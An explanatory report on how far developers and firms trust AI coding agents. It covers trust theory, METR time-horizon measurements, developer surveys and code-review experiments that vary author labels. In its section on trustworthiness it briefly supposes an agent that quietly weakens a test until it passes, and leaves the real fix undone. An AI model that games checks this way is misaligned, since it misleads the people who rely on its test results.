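# Trust in AI coding agents and the reliance of developers and firms on people

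## What it means to trust a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and tests, and can submit changes with little or no step-by-step direction. Earlier coding assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent takes a request in ordinary language and returns a finished change. Agents now write much of the world's new software, yet many developers and firms still want a person to write, check or answer for code before it reaches customers. A common explanation is that people trust people more than systems. Whether that is true depends on what "trust" means and which step of the work they have in mind.

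### The path of one change

In an invented example, an online shop wrongly adds sales tax to gift cards, and a customer complains. A developer tells the agent that gift cards should carry no sales tax. The agent searches the codebase, finds the function that computes tax and adds a condition for gift cards. It also writes a test, a short program that puts a gift card in a basket and checks that the tax is zero. Then it runs all the shop's other tests to see whether the edit broke anything else.

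Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that shows every added and deleted line. A second developer reads the lines, perhaps asks what happens when the basket also holds a pair of shoes, and approves the change. This code review is one kind of human check, which is a person's examination of a change or action before it takes effect. Someone then merges the pull request, accepting it into the main codebase. The last step is deployment, when scripts copy the new version onto the production system, the live software and data that customers or staff depend on. A mistake in the fix may take a developer an afternoon to correct if it is found before deployment, but after deployment it causes customers to pay the wrong amount.

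Firms used to divide software development among people with different experience. Stack Overflow's essay *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* describes how product managers set requirements, architects drew up the design, engineers built and reviewed the software, testers tried to break it, and operations staff watched it once it was live. This division also limited how much damage any one person or tool could do. An agent can now take on nearly all of these jobs.

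The path also separates two meanings of "human-written code". A person may have typed the code, or a person may have checked it and answer for it, whoever typed it. Answering for code means being accountable for it, so that an identifiable party has a duty to explain a failure, repair it and bear its consequences. Stack Overflow holds that whoever pushes a commit (a saved set of edits) owns that code, and whoever approves a pull request owns the approval. On that view, an agent can type the entire gift-card fix and two people can still answer for it, while an old script that one employee typed and nobody else read has had less human checking.

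Someone can answer for code without anyone having checked it thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by scientists who program, each describing one task they had given to an AI tool and how they judged the result. Just over half described running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person, although someone will put their name to the findings that rest on that code. The accounts rely on memory and come mostly from US universities, and professional teams usually have more tools and procedures for review.

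### Three decisions

Trust in a coding agent can refer to any of three decisions, which surveys and headlines tend to mix up. A developer can use an agent to write code, a team can merge what the agent wrote, and a firm can let the agent act on production systems, for instance by deploying its own fix or correcting past orders in the live database. The last decision requires permissions, which define the files, networks, credentials and commands the agent is allowed to use.

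The shop could reasonably say yes to the first, yes after review to the second, and no to the third. A survey question about how many developers use AI is relevant only to the first decision. Acceptance rates for agent pull requests are relevant to the second, but even a very high rate would not show how many of the firms accepting them would give an agent the password to the customer database.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

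Research on trust in machines is much older than coding agents. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" here covers people as well as machines. Reliance is what people do, such as merging code or granting access, whatever trust they report. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape people's trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention only if time, workload and other constraints permit.

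Trust and reliance don't always go together. Suppose the developer thinks the agent is poor at tax rules but merges its gift-card fix on Friday evening anyway, because a big sale starts the next morning and the one colleague who knows the tax code is on holiday. The developer is relying on the agent while trusting it very little. In other cases, a developer trusts the agent enough to let it merge its own work, but company rules forbid it. Adoption figures are therefore a poor measure of trust. In Stack Overflow's developer survey, use of AI rose from 76% to 84% while trust in it fell from 40% to 29%.

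*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account of trust between people at work, defines trust slightly differently, as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. Lee and See prefer to separate willingness, which is an intention, from the attitude behind it. For coding agents, both accounts mean in practice that trust is willingness to depend on a person or system whose conduct one cannot fully check. A reviewer who reads every line and reruns every test uses the agent's work but trusts the agent little. Mayer and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk.

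Their model also explains the three decisions. A person compares their trust in the other party with the perceived risk of the particular act, and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. The researchers write that the question "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "trust them to do what?" A developer can therefore accept an agent's draft and refuse it production access without being inconsistent or changing their opinion of the agent.

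In this model, a party's perceived trustworthiness depends on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles which that person finds acceptable. Ability applies easily to a coding agent. Integrity roughly corresponds to whether the agent fixes the tax function or quietly weakens the test until it passes. Benevolence is harder to apply. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own, so trust in its purpose has to rest on what its designers meant it to do. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties whom others perceive as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. It is unsettled whether an agent that plans its own work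 is more like a colleague or more like the weather, and people may well treat it as a colleague regardless.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the person or system is for the task at hand, so more trust is not necessarily better. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

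Developers' trust can also be about right on average but not vary with how well the system does each task. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-relevant coding tasks with an AI tool. The engineers trusted the tool about as much with security-critical code as with boilerplate (standard code reused across projects). None of them put security requirements in an opening prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. The sample is small, but it is hard to attribute the omission to ignorance.

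### What a time horizon can and cannot show

To calibrate their trust, people need some idea of how good the agents are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

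*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year if the pace held. The doubling time looks more certain than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way.

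A person might fix the gift-card bug in half an hour, far less than a working week, so a leading agent will very probably succeed. But for merging and deploying, a firm needs a more precise estimate of that probability. If a team merges a hundred small changes a week and one in a thousand does serious damage, it will have about five damaging changes a year. A test suite of ordinary size cannot detect a rate that low. METR (2026) put its suite at about 230 tasks in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Even a perfect score on 230 independent tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

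Repeating the tasks is of limited help because the result is often the same each time. When METR looked at tasks close to the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Failures cluster in particular kinds of task, and a firm does not know in advance whether its own tasks are among them. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method and the occasional broken task. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar upward trend. That seems reasonable, but a firm cannot tell from the trend how reliable its agent is today.

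The curve also doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. A run that stops with an error message and a run that wipes the order history each count as one failure. The test tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people with about as much context as a new hire. Skill at one task also doesn't carry over to every other. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Models have improved since, but an agent that edits files well may still be much worse at clicking through the control panel of a live system.

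### Three readings of "people trust people more than systems"

One reading of trust concerns the author label, the information a reviewer sees about who or what wrote the code. On this reading, people rate identical work lower when it is labeled as written by a machine. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers the same code with randomly assigned labels. Lower ratings under the machine label would support the claim, and equal or higher ratings would count against it.

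If agent code does contain more defects, reviewers who read it more sceptically because of its label are well calibrated, and only a penalty larger than the real difference in quality would be prejudice. Reviewers' ratings also may not match what they do. Lee and See cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. A good test would record whether reviewers merge the code as well as what they say about it.

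People may instead want accountability, and care who the author is only because a human author usually comes with someone to hold responsible. If so, they should be more willing to merge code when a named person or firm takes on the duty to explain and repair a failure, even though the code and its author stay the same. They should also resist anonymous human code about as much as agent code. This explanation is wrong if people still prefer human authors when responsibility is equal for human and agent code.

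Experiments that change only whether a partner is labelled as a person or a machine may unintentionally change who participants think will take the blame. Lee and See describe one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. In fact, the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate when participants believed the partner was a machine. One explanation is that operators felt they kept final responsibility when they delegated to a machine but shared it when they delegated to a person.

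On the remaining reading, trust depends on shared history. A reviewer who has read two hundred of a colleague's changes knows that she tends to get time zones wrong and money calculations right. In Mayer and colleagues' model, each time someone takes a risk on another party, the outcome revises their view of that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. An agent's record is a weaker basis for trust if the agent keeps changing, and Stack Overflow compares agents to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge are different every time. If this reading is right, an unknown contractor should get as much scrutiny as an agent, and scrutiny of an agent should ease as its good record grows and tighten again after a major update. It would be evidence against this reading if teams approved human strangers' work with little scrutiny while still doubting an agent with a long, good record. Such evidence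 would need care, since people often trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role.

One case would help to tell these readings apart. Suppose an agent writes the gift-card fix, and a colleague who has worked with the team for five years reads every line and puts her name to it. If the machine label itself lowers people's opinion, reviewers should still rate the fix lower than if she had written the same lines herself. If they want someone accountable, they should rate both versions the same, because she answers for both. If they rely on shared history, the prediction is less clear, since the team may know a lot about how she writes code and very little about how well she checks it.

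## How much work developers and firms now hand to agents

Developers hand agents much of their coding but far less of the work on live systems. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which cover the use of agents to write code better than they cover merging or production access. Most of the surveys' publishers sell something to developers, and their questions change from year to year, which has led to some misleading headlines about trust.

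### What developers said in 2026

The largest of these surveys is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow runs the survey itself. The company is best known for its question-and-answer site for programmers, but it also sells verified technical knowledge to firms that build or use AI, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that AI output needs checking.

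Stack Overflow's developer survey was open to anyone for seven weeks in the summer of 2026. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. It is hard to say how this skews the results. Many respondents said they now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting because they ask an AI instead are probably missing from the sample, and they may be the ones who trust AI most. The survey software also blocks people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and people in China may have problems with it, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026).

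Fewer than half of the respondents (14,304) answered the question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and each gave one answer.

| When respondents trust AI output | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
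| For many tasks, including important decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The most common answer describes something weaker than a willingness to depend on conduct that one cannot fully check. A developer who reads the gift-card fix and reruns the tests is relying on her own check at least as much as on the agent. Her answer does not show whether she would rely on the agent for a two-thousand-line change that nobody can easily verify. Because each person gave only one answer, the table cannot show how many of those who want easy verification would also keep AI to low-risk tasks.

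Developers use AI much more to write and debug code than to run it in production. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. In the online shop example, two thirds would have an AI write the tax fix, and one in five would use it to help release the fix or find out why the checkout is down.

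Distrust probably explains only part of that gap, because many developers never deploy anything themselves. The 20% can also include developers who use AI to troubleshoot production without giving an agent access to live systems, for example by pasting an error message from the live shop into a chatbot.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey, measures more directly what people let agents do. Of the 1,100 people who responded in April, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems.

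### The supposed jump from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare because the question changed. Stack Overflow presents the 2026 result as a huge increase, with more than 87% having some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked about trust in the *accuracy* of AI output, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The 87% combines every 2026 answer except "not for most tasks" and "not sure", so it includes developers who trust only what they can easily verify. A year earlier, those developers might well have chosen "somewhat distrust", since the need to check is a reason to doubt accuracy.

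The new answers can just as easily show a fall in trust. In 2026, 23% of respondents trusted AI with many tasks, whether or not these included important decisions, compared with 33% who trusted its accuracy in 2025. This comparison is no better than the publisher's. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), published only days before the results, called some comparisons between 2024 and 2025 "tricky" because the answer options had changed.

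Reports also give different figures for trust in 2025. That year 3.1% of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI output and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, a total of 33%. But Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%. These lower figures probably leave out the people who highly trust AI. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% somewhat trusted its accuracy and 2.7% highly trusted it. Trust therefore fell from 40% to just under 30% if only "somewhat trust" is counted, and from 43% to 33% if both answers are. The 31% in the 2026 comparison fits neither count. It matches the total for developers with more than ten years' experience, but that may be a coincidence.

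Much of the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI tools, and about 37,600 did. The trust question had 37,302 responses, so it seems that only current users saw it. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so nearly everyone answered both, including the roughly 21% who did not use AI. If none of these non-users trusted AI's accuracy, trust among users would have been 32.7 / 0.785, or about 42%, almost the same as the 43% in 2024.

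That assumption is extreme, and some of the fall may well be real. Stack Overflow publishes the individual answers, so anyone can check by separating users from non-users. Until someone does, there is only weak evidence for the popular claim that developers used AI more and trusted it less. The reported rise in use from 76% to 84% also includes people who only planned to use AI. Actual use rose from 62% to about 79%.

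Google's DORA research group, which studies how organisations build and release software, also asked about trust in 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, 90% of its roughly 5,000 respondents used AI, and 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". In the same survey, 61% never used agent mode, in which an AI tool carries out a task by itself. Most of the answers about trust therefore came from people who used AI for code suggestions and did the rest themselves.

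TechTarget says trust issues are rising, comparing the 70% who trusted AI at least somewhat in 2025 with 87.9% in 2024. But it also reports that 39.2% had little or no trust in 2024. The two 2024 figures add up to 127%, so the 87.9% presumably includes people who trusted AI "a little". Counted the same way in both years, the share who trusted AI at least somewhat rose from about 61% to 70%, while Stack Overflow reported a fall over the same period.

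DORA's 2025 edition appears to be its latest with figures on trust. A May 2026 DORA report covers the return on AI spending. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, summarizes that report as a warning that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems".

### Whether use builds trust

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 earlier surveys and found notably little analysis of agent workflows. Newer data suggest that people who use AI more also think better of it. In the October survey, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, against 62% of all respondents. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users.

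The most direct evidence comes from *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey that Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt ran in August and September 2026. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and kept 242 usable responses. Most respondents who named a country worked in Germany, and the researchers stress that the sample doesn't represent any particular population.

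They gave each person a usage score and a trust score between 0 and 1. The usage score is (L + 2I) / 3, where L stands for how long someone has used AI tools for development and I for how often they use coding agents. The trust score averages their agreement with four statements:

- AI tools make them more productive.
- AI coding tools are over-hyped (scored in reverse).
- The more experience they gain, the more of their work they let the tools do.
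- For many tasks, they trust the tools more than themselves.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.58, so differences in usage account for about a third of the variation in the trust score.

Part of this correlation is built into the scores. Someone who finds a tool unproductive is unlikely to use it several times a day, and Ververs and colleagues accept that agreement with the statements on productivity and on letting the tools do more rises with use "almost by definition". Only the last statement mentions trust, and agreement with it also rose with use. That is better evidence of a link between trust and use, although more agent users disagreed with the statement (47%) than agreed (36%).

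Ververs and colleagues believe that people learn to trust the tools by using them. In support of this, 68% of agent users said they let AI tools do more as they gain experience. A developer who has watched an agent get fifty small fixes right has a reason to give it a larger one, and may also have become better at describing tasks.

But a one-time survey would show much the same pattern if trust came first. Developers who expected little from agents may never have started using them, and those whose first attempts went badly may have stopped. In this sample, 27 people had tried an agent once or twice and not gone on to regular use. Their absence from the heavy users would raise that group's average trust even if nobody had changed their mind. The kind of work also matters, because someone who builds ordinary web pages probably gets better results from an agent than someone who maintains an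 unusual control system, and so has more reason to use it and to trust it.

Both probably happen, as Mayer and colleagues' model would predict. Researchers could measure the two effects by following the same developers for a year, or by giving a random half of a firm's teams access to an agent some months before the rest. In the second design, who chose to use the agent could not explain any later difference in trust.

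Most people kept the final decision even when they used agents heavily. Respondents also said who should do each of 19 tasks. Among agent users, 66% said the agent should mainly or wholly handle implementing a change and checking it with tests, and 36% said the same of reviewing a change for gaps and risks. Only 6% would let the agent make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship, while 86% kept that judgment mainly or wholly with a person, as did 96% of non-users.

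Doubts about ability alone can't easily explain the gap between 36% and 6%. A developer who thinks an agent can find the problems in a change should have some confidence in the change when the agent finds none. Her reluctance may have more to do with responsibility, since nearly all respondents thought developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

### Anthropic and everyone else

The AI company Anthropic said in a securities filing that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Elsewhere the shares are lower. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,258 web developers in which the average share of AI-generated code doubled in a year, from 28% to 56%. In the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) from Sonar, which sells software that checks code,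 developers put the share that was AI-generated or AI-assisted at 42%. Both surveys rely on developers' own estimates, and few people can say precisely how much of their code AI wrote.

The Anthropic figure shows who wrote the code, and does not mean the company lets Claude merge or deploy it without a check. According to the filing, the company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. So people at Anthropic must be reading much faster, reading only part of the code, or leaving much of the checking to machines.

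Some of the time AI saves on writing code may go into checking it. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

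A bank or hospital might not get the same results as Anthropic, whose staff know the model unusually well and can talk to the people who trained it if it keeps making a particular mistake. A bank buys the model from outside and has to adapt when the supplier changes it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that its product can do the work.

How much a team gains from AI also depends on its existing software. Drawing on the DORA survey, Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams gain when they can change parts of a system separately and get fast feedback, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gain little or nothing. A payment system that has grown over thirty years, with parts that only two people understand, is likely to have those problems. An agent's fix to one part may break another, and the tests that would reveal this may not exist.

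Mistakes are also harder to undo in some organizations than in others. If a change breaks a research experiment, an engineer can usually correct it and run the experiment again, but a hospital cannot take back a wrong dose, and a bank may not recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Labs also run live products for paying customers, though, and hospitals have plenty of code that can do little harm, such as the page that shows visitors where to park. It would make sense for both to let agents do more of the work on low-risk code.

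Banks and hospitals use agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 37% of all respondents used them daily. The share was 36% in healthcare, 31% in banking and financial services, and 55% in fintech (technology firms that offer financial services). The survey's 1,100 respondents were spread over at least 13 industries, so some of these groups must be small. If the difference between fintech and banking is real, handling money cannot fully explain banks' lower use, and older systems and stricter procedures may matter more. These percentages cover any work with agents, so a bank analyst who has one summarise reports every morning counts as a daily user.

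### What firms report about production access

Most figures on firms come from companies that sell monitoring or security software. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of firms use AI agents for IT operations and DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It also reports that 50% of agent projects are in production for limited uses and 23% are in production across the whole enterprise. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, and the report presents monitoring as essential for such agents.

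The 72% figure does not represent firms in general. Dynatrace (2026) describes the respondents as 919 leaders responsible for developing and implementing agentic AI, so firms without such projects had little chance of being included. "In production" is also ambiguous about how much an agent can do on its own, because a project is in production once staff or customers depend on it. The term covers an agent that can only read overnight alerts and summarise them for the engineer on duty, as well as one that restarts servers by itself.

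In *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) from New Relic, another seller of monitoring software, 62% of technology leaders said their teams confidently ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The report's summary overstates this as "62% ship without verifying". A team that skips the line-by-line check can still run thousands of tests, scan for security flaws and have a person read the code that handles payments.

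These results and the 60% in Stack Overflow's April survey who block unapproved changes may all be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Leaders and developers see different parts of the work, and shipping an agent's code is a separate decision from letting the agent change live systems. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, similarly reports that agents are among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that manual checks still determine what reaches production.

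A firm weighing production access would benefit from knowing how many agents can write to a live database or deploy by themselves, which of their actions need approval, and how often a person refuses it. Even if a firm knew this about its official agents, it might miss access that employees have granted on their own. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 16% of workers said they share login credentials and passwords with AI tools, and some give the tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases. Okta sells software that controls who can log in to what, so it benefits from concern about this. Still, an employee who pastes a database password into an agent's instructions has given it production access, even if the firm never approved it.

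## Whether people judge code by who wrote it

Experiments that change only the author label can separate a dislike of machine authors from a low opinion of machine-written code, which surveys cannot do. In the experiments that use code, AI involvement usually affects people's judgments less than one might expect. At Microsoft, engineers rated identical code lower when its author was given a junior job title, but stating that AI was used made no detectable difference. Yet reviewers say they trust AI-written changes much less than human-written ones, and block them far more readily when in doubt.

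### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even though it performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named the effect in *Algorithm aversion*, paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Some of them first saw the model make forecasts and how large its errors were. They chose the model less often than people who had not seen it work, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

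The same researchers later found a partial remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were much more likely to choose to use the model, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for work, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

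These findings are compatible. The people who preferred algorithmic advice had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were not experts. Professional developers are experts, and nearly all have seen an AI tool fail. A developer who finds that an agent's fix for gift cards also removes the tax on shoes may stop using the agent, yet forgive a colleague for the same mistake. She may also be happier with an agent if she can edit its code.

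But a reviewer can read code before deciding what to do with it, while nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. The source should therefore matter less for code than for a forecast, at least when the code is short enough to read properly.

### The experiment at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether author labels affected how 447 full-time software engineers at Microsoft reviewed code in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. One piece contained four deliberate bugs, two contained two each, and the last, a tic-tac-toe program written by an AI, contained none.

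The code supposedly came from four colleagues with gender-neutral names and pictures. Reese and Skylar were Level 1 engineers, the lowest grade, and Leslie and Pat were Principal Engineers. Within each pair, a random draw decided which author had used AI, so every reviewer saw all four combinations of rank and AI use. A second draw matched authors to code separately for each reviewer, so if AI users received lower ratings on average, the quality of their code could not be the reason.

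The AI label was a single sentence in the commit message, the short description attached to each commit, stating whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. After each review, the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security. They also rated the author's ability and how well words such as "skillful" and "lazy" described the author, and said whether they would recommend the author for a job.

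The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. On a combined score for the author's competence, AI users scored 0.034 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.130 lower to 0.061 higher. The researchers also report a Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, of -0.07. By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 counts as small.

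The engineers who reviewed the code did judge it partly by the author's job title. Level 1 authors scored 0.178 standard deviations lower than Principal authors on competence, and their code scored 0.148 lower on a combination of quality, readability and security. Reviewers also thought junior authors more likely to give up easily. The penalty did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

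In everyday work, rank may be a reasonable guide to quality. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) analyzed more than two million code reviews at Google and found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues converted this into standard deviations using ln(0.38) × √3/π, which gives -0.53, and compared it with the 0.178 in their own experiment. On this very rough estimate, the label accounts for about a third of the difference at Google. The rest could come from real differences in the work. A similar comparison for agents would show how much of reviewers' resistance to agent code comes from the label.

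The Microsoft result rules out a large AI penalty but not a modest one. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the penalty would be 0.130, nearly three quarters of the penalty for junior authors. The AI label was also harder to see than the author's title, because the title stayed at the top of the screen beside a photo and the label appeared only in the commit message. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed the label. Some clearly had, since among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not. Reviewers who missed the label would have pulled the measured effect towards zero.

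The engineers also never had to approve or reject the code. Neither label changed how many comments they left or whether they recommended the author for a job. So even the junior penalty is a finding about opinions, and it may not affect whether engineers merge the code.

The experiment's main limitation is that the label described a person who had used AI as a tool. Leslie was still the author and was responsible for the code. Someone who would never merge a change that an agent had written and submitted alone could reasonably rate Leslie's AI-assisted code as highly as Pat's. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers penalize a colleague for using AI, not how they treat an autonomous agent. Many agents now list themselves as co-authors in the commit, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may react differently to that.

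### Where other experiments found a penalty

Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) ran a similar experiment at a large Chinese technology company and found a clear penalty for using AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report in *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

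The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Butler and colleagues summarize the effect as d = -0.46 among non-adopters and -0.02 among adopters. Adopters made up only 41% of the company's engineers. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. If all of them count as adopters, the average penalty predicted from the Chinese figures is 0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46, or about 0.03, very close to what Butler and colleagues measured. But only 55% of the Microsoft engineers used AI often or always. If only they count, the predicted penalty is about 0.22, well outside the confidence interval. The results of the two experiments are therefore consistent if even occasional use goes with the absence of a penalty.

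As in the survey data on use and trust, though, engineers who already thought well of AI may have been more likely to adopt it.

There is also evidence that people who use AI penalize others who use it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in thirteen experiments that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its output. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

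Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty as a loss of legitimacy: people see using AI as an improper way to do the job. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* divides legitimacy into whether the work seems typical of the profession, committed and authentic. If that account is right, programmers should be relatively forgiving of AI use. Students may feel that a professor owes them a personal reading of their essays. But at a firm where nearly everyone uses AI, using it to write a tax function is typical, and few people care whether the function is an authentic expression of its author.

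The larger problem is that most of these findings are about people's opinions of the engineer rather than the code. A reviewer can think less of an engineer for letting an AI write the code and still accept it. Experiments on decisions about code are more relevant to the claim that people rate code lower because a machine wrote it.

In one of these, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine, while recording their eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted pull requests less often when they were labeled as machine-written. The supposed machine author was fully autonomous, so the study is closer to the case of coding agents than the Microsoft study is. But it predates modern coding agents, and the machine was an automatic repair tool of a kind that few people would have trusted with important work.

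Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. They varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was right or wrong, and whether the label named a human or an AI as its source. The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions. Complexity did, with participants accepting more of the wrong revisions when the code was hard to follow. This does not prove that the label has no effect, but a team worried about bad merges would probably gain more from asking for simpler changes than from finding out who wrote them.

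### What a label does to attention

A reviewer may work harder to reach the same decision. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. The labeled passages varied between participants.

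Participants looked at the same code for longer when it was labeled as AI-written. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage, but made no real difference on very short ones. Many participants said they had read the AI-labeled code more thoroughly, but there was no sign of this in the eye-tracking data. Shorter jumps between the points where their eyes rested would have indicated closer reading, but the jumps were about as long with the label as without it.

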